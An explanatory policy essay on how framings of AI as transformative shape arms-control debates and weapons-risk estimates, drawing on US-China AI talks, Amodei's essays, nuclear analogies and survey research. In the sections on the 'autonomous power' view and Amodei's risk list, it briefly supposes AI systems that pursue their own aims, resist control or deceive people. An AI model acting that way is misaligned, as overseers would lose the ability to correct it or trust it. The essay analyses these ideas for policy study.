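# How visions of transformative AI shape arms control and estimates of weapons risk

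## What does it mean to frame AI as transformative in a security debate?

Governments, AI companies and security analysts often describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a technology that will bring very large benefits and dangers. Diplomats now use the same terms. After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the name President Donald Trump prefers because, he says, "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

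Accepting that phrase means treating AI as one object with its own risks and benefits, when these might instead belong to particular uses, owners or institutions. It also means accepting that both are large enough to occupy two heads of state. The name "super intelligence" presupposes an answer to the question on which experts disagree most, which is how capable these systems are or will become. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's notice of the same agreement, mentions the risks and benefits but not super intelligence. China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. The two governments therefore differ over what to call the technology, but both refer to its risks and benefits together.

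### The vocabulary

Framing means describing an issue in a way that makes some features, causes and remedies stand out more than others. It is unavoidable, and calling something a frame is not a criticism. Two officials may agree about every test result for an AI model and still want different rules for it because one thinks of it as a research assistant and the other as a tutor for bomb-makers.

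Transformative AI is AI that people expect to change society or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Someone can expect this of future AI while thinking poorly of present systems. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses across the whole economy, unlike a single weapon. A dual-use technology has both peaceful and hostile applications. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the typical example of a system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset but may also lower the barriers to harmful experiments. A technology can be dual use without being general-purpose, as a uranium enrichment plant is. Being general-purpose and militarily useful also doesn't make a technology a subject of arms control, since every army uses electricity and nobody negotiates limits on it.

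That difference complicates arms control, which covers agreed limits or rules on the development, possession, spread or use of weapons, together with verification and confidence-building. The major treaties of the last century, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, dealt with physically bounded dangers that experts understood fairly well. Inspectors can count missiles, but a general-purpose technology has no obvious unit to count, so negotiators tend to fall back on rules of use and channels for communication. The Washington agreement included a channel for reporting incidents, and by 19 November 2026, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

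Security scholars use the term "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. The term refers only to the presentation, so officials can securitise a danger that is real. Securitisation makes it easier for a minister to introduce secrecy or emergency spending that they would normally have to defend at length.

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared picture of a future made possible by technology, which institutions act on in the present. For example, a defence ministry might buy drones today because its planners picture the next war as a fight between machines. In *Interrogating the imaginary turn*, Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts (2026) distinguish the imaginary from the imagination, which sits mainly in the individual. They warn that security scholars have used the term faster than they have worked out what it means, and have paid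 little attention to how to study imaginaries, which is a reason to use it sparingly. They also note that the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed a "failure of imagination" in the US security services. Security officials have to picture things that have not happened yet, but it is hard for them to notice when they are relying on that picture instead of evidence.

### One premise under the hope and the fear

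The Federation of American Scientists sorts opinion about AI's future into three broad views. People who hold the "mirage" view think that today's systems are overhyped and will stay limited, that selected demonstrations and badly designed tests make them look more general than they are, and that the grandest forecasts mostly serve to sustain investment. Those who hold the "normal technology" view think that AI is powerful, but that its effects come through firms, armies and bureaucracies that need decades to reorganise around it. Those who hold the "autonomous power" view think that current systems may lead, possibly within years, to machines far more capable than people, which could pursue their own aims and resist control.

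The boldest promises and the worst warnings about AI both come from the autonomous power view. They "stem from the same premise", the Federation's analysts write, that sufficiently capable AI could multiply human effort in almost any field and also act for itself with great skill. Suppose, for example, that a future system can design a vaccine against a new virus with little expert help. It would need to understand viruses, plan a long series of experiments and correct them along the way. Those abilities would also be useful to someone who wanted a more dangerous virus, so a person who believes AI could design the vaccine already has much of the reason to believe it could help make a weapon.

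Highly capable AI would not by itself produce great benefit or great harm. The benefit also requires that people adopt it and that clinics and regulators keep up. The harm also requires that someone hostile gets access, wants to use it, and meets defences that fail. These conditions have little to do with each other, so someone can accept that AI will be highly capable and still doubt the promise or the danger. Someone who rejects that premise has reason to doubt both. If AI cannot reliably do the work of a junior researcher, it will neither cure cancer nor teach a terrorist to grow a pathogen, and an argument over how to balance the two is about things that will not happen. Such a sceptic still sees more familiar harms in fraud, bad procurement, money sunk into a bubble, and officials who neglect all this while they plan for superintelligence.

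The strong form of the mirage view is hard to reconcile with what frontier systems could already do. In May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists listed writing and debugging software and analysing technical literature among these systems' abilities. The view's narrower warning is better supported, because performance was still uneven across tasks, and a model that solved a hard coding problem might fail on a closely related one.

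The think tank's analysts count six disagreements among the three views, and several are not about facts, which makes the views harder to reconcile than if they disputed a single fact. The deepest disagreement is about agency, meaning who or what is acting. Warnings about losing control of AI sound exaggerated to people who think it can never be an actor, while those who think it can be one find a focus on human misuse incomplete. People also study different things, such as a curve of test scores, a failed government purchase, or a system that does not exist yet, and each may be right about their own subject. They reason from different precedents (cryptocurrency, electricity, biological evolution) and so expect different outcomes. They disagree about pace, and in particular about whether the bottleneck is building better models or getting institutions to use them. They also use "safety" differently,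 with some meaning protection from accidents, others protection from hostile users, and a third group protection from disobedient machines.

The remaining disagreement, about evidence, may be the most awkward for weapons policy. Some analysts extrapolate from test scores while others want records of real use, which is an ordinary scientific disagreement. But a third group thinks the worst dangers could arrive before anyone can gather such records. A lack of proof does not reassure this group, and it is not obvious what result would change their minds. To critics, their claim looks impossible to refute. The group replies that an irreversible harm leaves no second chance to collect data, and neither argument refutes the other.

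*Converging Risks* describes three views of AI, but the Federation of American Scientists conducts the rest of its analysis largely through two of them, normal technology and autonomous power, on the ground that they make global risks most visible. This is a sensible way to study severe risks, but it also frames the findings, since analysts who begin by setting aside the third view, the mirage view, are unlikely to conclude that a risk was a mirage. This choice matters more than the report's funding, which came from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The report carries a statement that its views do not necessarily reflect the funder's.

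### Four framings and the policies that go with them

When a belief about AI's trajectory enters a security debate, it is usually already tied to a purpose. Four combinations of belief and purpose recur.

Trump treated AI as a contest to be won when he spoke to reporters the day after Xi's visit ended. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the lead was at least a year and saw no reason to open American work to the Chinese. People who see AI as a contest want speed, secrecy and limits on what the rival can buy. They need not believe in superintelligence, since a general who expects AI only to improve logistics and targeting can still want to have it first. But they must believe that a lead is worth having, which rules out the mirage view. The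 Federation's three views omit the contest because they sort people by what they expect of the technology, while this framing depends on whom people fear.

Others start from a catastrophe they want to prevent, such as a terrorist group with a pathogen or a system that nobody can switch off, and work backwards from it. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent's list of topics the US-China talks might take up included both uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The proposed remedies address the danger at its source by controlling the most capable models, the computing power that trains them, and the data centres that house them. For those who take the autonomous power view, even a low or very uncertain chance of human extinction can be enough to make preventing it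 the top priority.

Both framings lend themselves to securitisation, but they justify opposite exceptional measures. The measure is to build AI faster if the threat to survival is a rival with better AI, and to hold the technology back if the threat is the technology itself. An official can easily believe in both threats, and the claim that AI is transformative supports each equally well.

Describing AI in terms of "risks and benefits" treats it as a mixed technology to be managed. People who use this framing accept that AI will remain dual-use, and want to keep the good uses while making the bad ones harder. Most of the Federation of American Scientists' recommendations take this approach: continued testing after release, restricted access to capabilities that favour attackers, and independent review before anyone builds AI into military decisions or biological design. The framing appeals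 to diplomats because a government can sign a text that uses it without revealing how large it thinks the risks or benefits are. Leaving out those estimates is also a weakness, because without them there is no guidance on how much benefit to give up for how much safety.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known statement of the view that AI is an ordinary technology that changes things gradually. They object to treating AI as a separate species, but they do not mean to play down its impact. People who hold this view like to compare AI to electricity, which mattered enormously but raised productivity only as owners reorganised their factories around it. The view leads to undramatic policies, such as training workers, adopting AI carefully, regulating it and building organisations that learn from their mistakes.

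On this view, as the Federation of American Scientists describes it, AI may still bring a transition on the scale of earlier industrial revolutions, which would make it transformative in the sense defined above. Readers often mistake the view for scepticism about AI, but people who hold it doubt that the change will be sudden and that machines, rather than people, will be the ones acting. They still take weapons risks seriously. One of their worries is that AI will help people with limited technical skill do more in computer attacks and perhaps in biology.

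### Where a framing enters a weapons risk estimate

None of these framings is an estimate. Analysts who want one usually break the risk into parts, and the Federation of American Scientists uses a formula familiar from US homeland security and intelligence work:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

A threat is an actor with both the capability and the intent to do harm. A vulnerability is a weakness in a machine or an institution that the actor can exploit. Consequence is the harm that follows.

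Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 10% chance that some group seriously wants to release a pathogen, a 5% chance that such a group can make it, a 50% chance that the release gets past public health defences, and 2,000 deaths if it does. The expected toll is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 2,000, or 5 deaths a year. If AI doubles the chance that the group can make the pathogen, the toll rises to 10. If an analyst instead assumes that AI would make the pathogen kill 2 million people, the toll rises to 5,000, even though nobody has learned anything new about any group. If no group wants to release a pathogen, the expected toll is zero regardless of what AI can do.

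People who disagree about what an AI system can do tend to disagree about what counts as evidence. A high score on virology questions does not show that a model can help someone carry out harmful work in a laboratory, and a model with a low score may still pose a danger that appears only when a determined user connects it to other tools. Analysts who expect AI to be transformative are inclined to treat a test score as an early sign of that transformation, while those who expect gradual change treat it as a measure of performance on that test. To estimate weapons risk, analysts need to know the uplift, which is the ability an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. Controlled trials can measure some of this.

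Intent gets less attention, perhaps because AI seems to change it less. But planners who think in terms of a contest may assume that the rival means harm. On the autonomous power view, an AI system can also be an actor with aims that its makers did not choose, so a survey of hostile states and terrorist groups is no longer complete.

People who regard AI as ordinary technology focus most on vulnerability, such as an operator who trusts the machine too much or software that works in a pilot project but fails in the field. Vulnerability is also the part of a risk estimate that is easiest to leave unchanged when thinking about catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists uses polio to show why that is a mistake, since vaccination greatly reduced the risk even though the virus survived. Because AI helps defenders as well as attackers, an estimate will be too high if it updates only the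 attackers' side, and too low if it credits defenders with tools they have not yet installed.

A single assumption about consequence can outweigh everything else in a risk estimate, as in the invented example. Past attacks provide some check on these assumptions, but they are a poor guide if AI does make worse weapons possible, so neither the cautious figure nor the alarming one is right by default. Arms control has addressed vulnerability and consequence by different means. Hotlines and early-warning protocols made governments less likely to misread each other in a crisis, while treaties such as New START limited the damage a war could do by capping the size of arsenals.

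The parts of the formula affect one another, although multiplying them suggests that they are independent. Attackers adapt to defences, and the effects of one event shape what people attempt next, so the Federation of American Scientists treats the formula as a rule of thumb rather than a literal equation. Framing can also link the parts, because a claim about capability can raise intent. This would happen if officials announced that AI had put biological weapons within anyone's reach, and a group that had never considered such weapons began to do so.

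## What does pairing great promise with great danger do in an argument?

Officials usually encounter claims about AI's promise and danger in arguments for some kind of action. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made several such arguments. His 38-page essay from January 2026 is convenient to analyze because in it he makes claims about how powerful AI will be, what could go wrong, who should act and what they should do. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others.

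### One argument, step by step

Amodei describes future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Quartz counted 12 times in his essay. Readers are meant to picture millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate, working at machine speed and coordinating flawlessly. These systems could work on curing cancer or on making nerve agents, so the same image supports both the promise and the danger.

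Amodei writes that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), and he doubts that our social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield it. He treats this mismatch as the most serious security threat "faced in a century, possibly ever" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His list of risks starts with AI systems that act recklessly, deceive people or behave unstably.

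The warning therefore depends on both how fast AI advances and how fast the institutions meant to govern it can act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay from June 2026, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. As evidence of AI's speed, he says that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He sees similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. The claim about code is the easiest to check, although the companies measure it themselves. The claim about biology matters more for weapons but is harder to check, because a model's skill at answering biological questions may not carry over to laboratory work.

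Institutions can move faster than the comparison with Treebeard suggests. A parliament can pass a law in days once its members believe they face an emergency. A speaker who convinces lawmakers that they are too slow therefore creates some of the urgency and makes them a little faster. But haste is risky in weapons policy, because verification rules and definitions take years to get right.

Amodei wants AI developers to act first. He wants them to train advanced models on a "constitution", a written set of values and principles that guides the model during training. He also wants them to diagnose problems in their models, monitor them constantly and publish what they find. Legislators would then require every frontier AI company to do the same. He calls transparency legislation "the right place to start".

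A disclosure law is a mild response to the worst threat in a century. Securitisation usually helps justify exceptional measures, and this one is ordinary. A critic may suspect that the danger is included to impress readers, while the remedy was chosen because it demands little. A more charitable reading is that nobody yet knows enough to write a stricter law, and that disclosure would produce the information needed for one. The phrase "to start" fits that reading, but it leaves open what would come next and what evidence would trigger it.

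Amodei's essay calls the coming period a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and the word "inevitable" limits the choices more than any of the essay's requests. If powerful AI is inevitable, nobody needs to ask whether to build it, only who builds it and how carefully. The sentence about humanity being "handed" power has a similar effect because it leaves out who is handing it over, and Anthropic is one of the companies doing so. Amodei partly acknowledges this problem when he calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", meaning that the money makes restraint very hard. But an outcome that money makes hard to prevent is different from one that nobody can prevent, and laws and treaties exist largely to deal with the first kind.

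President Trump also expects AI to be enormously powerful, but in September 2026 he refused to put "brakes" on American AI. The danger he has in mind is losing the lead over China, so he and Amodei could agree on every forecast of what AI will do by 2030 and still disagree about a disclosure law.

### What the promise adds to the warning

Pairing great promise with great danger favours building AI under supervision. If AI offered only a chance of catastrophe, nobody would have a reason to build it, even carefully. Promise without danger would be a reason to build it quickly. Once supervision is the goal, the people best placed to provide it appear to be those who understand the technology, many of whom work for the companies building it.

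As an invented example, suppose that advanced AI would bring a benefit of 100 and carry a 20% chance of a harm of 1,000. Building it without safeguards has an expected value of 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −100, so a ban, with a value of 0, is better. If safeguards that reduce the benefit by 10 also cut the chance of harm to 2%, building with them is worth 100 − 10 − 20, or 70, which is better than either alternative. If they cut the chance only to 12%, building with them is worth 100 − 10 − 120, or −30, and the ban is better.

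The benefit and the harm are the same size in both versions, and the answer changes because the safeguards work better in one than in the other. Speeches about promise and danger concentrate on the 100 and the 1,000, which are the most dramatic numbers and the hardest to check. Engineers and inspectors can at least partly test how well safeguards work, so an official who hears the argument should ask about that first.

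The calculation also assumes that a ban would give up the whole benefit, which may be wrong. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict how proteins fold, and the system that did this was a specialised tool, far narrower than general AI. If specialised tools can deliver much of the medical benefit, restricting the most general systems would sacrifice less of that benefit than the pairing implies. Hassabis himself would probably disagree, since he expects general AI to solve "root-node problems", those whose solutions unlock many others, such as finding new sources of energy. When a speaker presents the promise and the danger together, it is easy to miss this disagreement about how much of the benefit depends on generality.

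### From prohibition to risk management

Political scientists have looked for the same shift in the official language of arms control. In *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, Baldus and Ferl (2026) start by asking why fear of the end of the world has not produced stronger rules for nuclear weapons and military AI. People describe both as super weapons that could bring catastrophe, yet efforts to regulate them have run into disputes, stalled or collapsed.

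Part of their answer is that fear of these weapons usually comes with claims that they are indispensable to the survival of states and to the international security order. Baldus and Ferl use the term "apocalyptic imaginary" for a shared vision of the future that contains both the utopian and the dystopian side of a destructive technology. It is a military version of the promise-and-danger framing, in which the promise is national survival instead of medical cures.

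They studied it by comparing high-level official documents produced under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the United Nations treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. They identify two imaginaries in both sets of documents, which they call exceptionalism and control, and argue that each produces its own governance practices. They find that these shared visions shape regulation so that governments increasingly put risk management and non-proliferation ahead of a broader discussion of disarmament or of preventive prohibitions, which ban a weapon before armies field it.

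Risk management is meant to make accidents and misuse of an existing weapon less likely. Non-proliferation is meant to keep the weapon from spreading beyond the states that already have it. Disarmament and prohibition are meant to bring about a world without it. A state that owns the weapon can easily accept the first two policies, because they let it keep the weapon.

The two imaginaries, exceptionalism and control, could plausibly lead there. If a technology is exceptional, the usual instruments for banning weapons seem not to fit it, and states can say that it needs a special regime, usually one designed by those who already have the technology. If people believe that such a technology can be controlled, the obvious question becomes who should control it. Asking whether it should exist at all starts to seem pointless, and keeping the weapon seems responsible.

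In the debate about autonomous weapons, for example, almost every government can support "meaningful human control" because the phrase is vague enough to cover very different amounts of human involvement. Promising such control can reassure people without settling which weapons a state gives up. Critics fear that this vagueness could make certain kinds of algorithmic warfare look legitimate.

In climate politics, too, politicians speak of crisis and even apocalypse, and then adopt piecemeal technical measures. Some scholars think the two are connected, because a large enough danger makes extensive small-scale administration seem justified when it would otherwise look intrusive. Amodei's January essay follows much the same pattern, warning of civilisation-level damage and proposing disclosure rules.

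Comparing documents can show that apocalyptic language and a preference for risk management appear together, but not that the language caused the preference. States that own nuclear weapons or lead in military AI have obvious reasons to avoid bans, and they would choose words to suit those reasons. Researchers in this tradition mostly accept this limit. Biegon and colleagues explain that scholars of imaginaries tend to examine how a policy became possible and do not test hypotheses about general causes. Biegon and colleagues add that most of this work relies on texts, largely from Europe and North America, and that shared visions affect world politics only through what people do with them.

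Biegon and colleagues describe imaginaries as "performative", meaning that describing a thing can help to bring it about. Calling a weapon "disruptive" can lead armies to change how they work more than the weapon's technical abilities warrant. For example, a general might reorganise a division around a drone that does not yet work well because it has been described as disruptive.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in which governments banned biological weapons altogether in the 1970s, is an older case that points the other way. Horror of what such weapons could do was among the arguments for the ban. A writer for Tech Policy Press argues more generally that fear of extreme harm has helped arms control, citing nuclear and biological weapons. The writer thinks military AI deserves such fear because it may be too fast and complex for humans to oversee effectively.

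The biological case suggests that Baldus and Ferl's argument depends on how much people expect from the weapon. Many governments had concluded by then that germs made poor weapons, so fear met little resistance from people who believed states needed them. Fear seems to favour prohibition when few people expect much from a weapon, and management when many do. If so, the promise does more than the danger to move the debate away from a ban. One treaty cannot establish this, but if true, it would explain why the same kind of fear has led to such different rules.

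### Religious language and the standing of developers

People who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across the board, sometimes describe it in terms that religious believers use for the end of the world. Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, centres his criticism on this resemblance in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with judgement, salvation and the end of history. Lindsay finds that accounts of AGI also have prophets who give a date, a godlike machine, a faithful few who upload their minds and live for ever, and a catastrophe for everyone else.

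Lindsay's label implies that enthusiasts sound religious, but his more serious charge is that their stories permit any conclusion. His main example is the last book by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two others. The book predicts that AI will be both a key determinant of order in the world and a destabilising force. Leaders will be unable to trust their most solid intelligence, yet machines will be able to kill with very little uncertainty. Lindsay compares this to the principle of explosion, a rule of logic by which any statement follows from a contradiction. If a statement P is true, then "P or Q" is true for any Q. If P is also false, then Q must be true.

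The comparison goes too far, because the book's claims do not strictly contradict one another. A commander could have very accurate missiles and still receive forged reports about where the enemy is. But the objection holds in a weaker form, because a story that covers order, chaos, domination by one power and loss of control by every power will fit whatever happens, and an official can use it to support almost any policy.

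Lindsay's other examples show how much those policies can differ. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, wants an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. The investor Peter Thiel also uses apocalyptic language, but he fears a global tyranny that gains power by promising to prevent such disasters, and he counts Yudkowsky among the candidates for Antichrist. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote an essay on AGI that was widely read in the industry, expects AGI to give its owner a decisive military advantage.

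Loose definitions of AGI make this pairing easier. Lindsay notes that AGI can mean human-level intelligence, superiority in every area, competence at economically useful tasks, or a new form of superintelligent life. The fourth is far less likely than the third, and far more frightening. A speaker can defend a forecast using the third definition and then draw security conclusions that only the fourth supports. A claim that AGI will upset the nuclear balance is hard to assess without knowing which definition the speaker has in mind.

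Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds people in every cognitive ability. His argument is mainly philosophical: computers cannot make moral and institutional commitments to a shared world or, as the philosopher John Haugeland put it, they "don't give a damn". War depends on judgements about goals and values, so Lindsay expects people to remain central to it however good the sensors and weapons become.

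Even if Lindsay is right, his argument has little bearing on many weapons risks. A system that cares about nothing could still help someone build a weapon, and it would only need to supply the skill that person lacks, not exceed humans at everything. His argument is stronger against stories in which AI takes over command or makes an army unbeatable than against claims about uplift. Lindsay worries more about the politics of 2027 than about AGI, and the dangers he lists are more familiar: leaders may go to war because they expect too much of AI, officers may lose the habit of reading and thinking, money may go to machines when people need it, and disappointing returns may cause a financial crisis.

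Zweibelson (2026) does not use the religious comparison as an insult. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, his article from Marine Corps University Press, proposes "techno-eschatology" as a new philosophy of war. He expects AI to exceed human cognition within a decade, and argues that conventional strategic or military frameworks will not be able to contain or manage it. The article shows how an expectation about technology can justify exceptional measures. If existing strategy is useless against AGI, the treaties and command arrangements built on that strategy lose their authority too, even before AGI exists.

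Apocalyptic stories also raise the standing of those who tell them. *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) collects short essays on AI and war. In one of them, the political theorist Elke Schwarz traces this pattern back to Joachim of Fiore, a medieval abbot who divided history into ages. His scheme suggested that people could forecast the course of history by study and deduction, which made knowledge of the end something experts could have. In Schwarz's account, technology later became the means of carrying humanity towards salvation, and technology leaders became the interpreters. An official who believes that AI is a near-divine force that only its makers understand will naturally ask them what to do.

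Schwarz objects that this hides the role of AI's makers. The people who warn about what AI may become are also deciding what to build, how fast to build it and whom to sell it to. She adds, borrowing another scholar's phrase, that apocalyptic stories "shock-frost" debate, because questions about who owns AI or benefits from it seem petty when human survival is at issue.

Developers see models before release, test them and read the logs when something goes wrong, so they know things that outsiders do not, and a government that refused their advice would lose useful information. But their expertise is narrower than their reputation suggests. Training a model teaches them a lot about what it can do, but very little about how terrorist groups recruit chemists or why a treaty's inspectors failed. A weapons risk estimate needs all of this knowledge, so a developer can be the best source on capability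 without having any special authority on intent or consequences.

Political theorists have also defended apocalyptic language when it comes from people without power. Climate activists use it to force a neglected danger onto the agenda, and on this view such language should be judged by who uses it and what cause it serves. The same words have a different effect coming from a chief executive inside a parliament than from a campaigner outside it.

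### Does the speaker's interest discredit the warning?

The companies that warn about AI also sell it, and critics suspect that they use the warnings as marketing. Quartz describes Amodei's January essay as both a threat assessment and a "positioning statement". Lindsay argues more broadly that visions of paradise and of apocalypse both help to sell AI products and policies, and he cites a Morgan Stanley projection that cumulative investment in US data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029.

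The charge contains several claims. One is that danger works as advertising, since a system that could threaten civilisation must also be able to do a company's accounts. This is plausible, but a frightening product also attracts regulators and puts off some customers, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. Another is that safety rules protect established firms from newcomers, because small firms find the cost of compliance harder to bear. That depends on which firms the law covers. Amodei's proposal covers "every frontier AI company", and these are few and rich. It would apply to a newcomer trying to reach the frontier, but not to a start-up that builds on someone else's model. A third claim is that defence contractors and procurement offices benefit when officials fear that China or Russia will reach superintelligence first. This gives them an interest in a race, which conflicts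 with any interest in strict limits.

A speaker's interest is a reason to give their testimony less weight. How much less depends on how likely they would be to give the same warning if the danger were not real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. A disinterested expert would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. After hearing the expert's warning, the official should raise the estimate to about 33%. A company that profits from alarm might warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. If the official heard only the company's warning, the estimate should rise to only about 11%.

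Neither warning lowers the official's estimate below 10%. It is a mistake to conclude that the danger isn't real because a company has an interest in it, and also a mistake to take the company's word for it. Because of that interest, the company's warning is almost worthless as testimony, so the official needs other evidence, such as tests run by outsiders.

Defenders of Amodei often answer the charge by vouching for his sincerity. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the newsletter writer saanyaojha rejects the idea that he is protecting his market position, and describes him as someone close to the frontier who feels obliged to say what is coming and admits where he could be wrong. That may be accurate, but sincere people often make bad forecasts, and working on a technology all day can lead someone to overrate it even if they aren't thinking about profit. His admissions are more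 useful than his sincerity because readers can use them to decide what to check.

Better evidence comes from people with different interests. Yudkowsky's moratorium would end the frontier companies' main business, so selling AI cannot be his motive. The story is also older than today's companies. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) traces the dream of a technological paradise to the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and relies on a 2008 study by the scholar of religion Robert Geraci, published well before there was a market in large language models. Commercial interest therefore did not create the story, though it may have amplified it and affected which parts were repeated.

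None of this shows that the older speakers, or those with less at stake, are right, since they may share a mistake. People who play down the danger can also have a stake. A firm that dislikes regulation gains when officials believe there is nothing to regulate, and Thiel, who fears regulators more than AI, is an investor.

A speaker's requests can help show whether the speaker is sincere or seeking an advantage. A request that would badly set back the speaker's own interests is stronger evidence of belief than one that would barely affect them. A company that already publishes its test results would lose little under a disclosure law but much more under a binding limit on its own training. The January essay's central request is therefore weak evidence either way, because both a sincere person who thought disclosure should come first and a shrewd competitor would make it.

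### What audiences do with the message

Critics of AI companies have often made a more specific version of Schwarz's claim that apocalyptic stories freeze debate. They say talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and disinformation. Researchers can test this, at least among the public.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online survey experiments, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. They had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and they preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The researchers then measured how much participants worried about different kinds of harm.

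Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, so that concern had plenty of room to fall. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and more of it for one danger leaves less for another.

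The study is weaker evidence about months or years of repetition, because participants read only a few headlines and gave their answers soon afterwards. It also showed the catastrophic and hopeful headlines to separate groups, which was the right way to isolate their effects. Amodei's essays present promise and danger together, and the combination might affect readers differently from either part alone. People who hear both could become more willing to accept supervised development than people who hear only one, as we would expect from the arithmetic above, but these experiments were not designed to measure that.

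Surveys of readers also don't measure how common a framing is in what they read. *Mainframes* (2020), by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analyzed more than 4,000 English-language articles over seven years. The number of articles that described AI development as a competition rose, but their share of all articles about AI fell because coverage of other aspects grew faster. Someone who followed only the stories about competition could easily have concluded that the idea was taking over. The study predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show the balance of coverage today, but it gives reason for caution about judging a framing's influence by how often one notices it.

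Displacement could occur in policy even where it does not occur in public opinion. A citizen can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings and an arms control delegation has only so many days. If a ministry moves its three chemical weapons specialists to a new unit on superintelligence, their work on chemical weapons stops, whatever the public thinks. To detect this, researchers would have to track agendas, staff and budgets before and after the warnings, and compare them with those of governments that heard the warnings and did not respond.

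Public opinion may also be a poor predictor of what governments do. Voters rarely choose a party because of the wording of an arms control text, and the officials who draft such texts hear from companies, generals and allies far more often than from survey panels. Baldus and Ferl's documents are closer to these decisions than surveys are, but they record only what governments were willing to write down after the private arguments were over. A delegation that says "risk management" may have found apocalyptic warnings persuasive, or it may have wanted to keep its weapons and found the phrase convenient. Drafts, instructions to negotiators and interviews with the people who wrote them would help show which explanation is right.

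## What changes when AI is likened to the atomic bomb or its development to an arms race?

People who warn about AI often compare it to nuclear weapons, and people who want their country to build more AI often describe its development as an arms race. Both comparisons come from the Cold War and can appear in the same speech, but they affect different parts of a risk estimate, and an official can accept one without the other. Comparing AI to the bomb raises the assumed severity of harm. Calling its development a race implies that a rival intends to get ahead and will exploit any time spent on caution.

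### The atomic bargain and its revival

Soon after Hiroshima, governments began looking for a way to have nuclear energy without nuclear war. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it. In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The nuclear powers would hand over some of their fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and an international agency would use it for medicine, farming and electricity generation.

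That agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was founded in 1957. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange explicit. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection. In return, they kept the right to peaceful technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

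This was an early promise-and-danger framing. Unlike in most speeches about AI, the promised benefits gave countries a reason to accept controls, and they let inspectors in because they wanted reactors. But peaceful help also spread skills and materials useful for weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

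Some researchers want to repeat the nuclear bargain with AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. In one of them, Cullen O'Keefe proposes "Chips for Peace", under which member states would regulate the most capable AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly deny essential inputs such as advanced chips to states that stayed out. A supplier can cut off access to an AI model more easily than it can take back a reactor, which might make this bargain easier to enforce but could also make states wary of joining.

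The nuclear comparison reached a much wider audience in 2023. That May, President Joe Biden told the heads of AI companies that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger" (McNamara, 2024, *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*). The same month, hundreds of leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction, as it should with other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat*).

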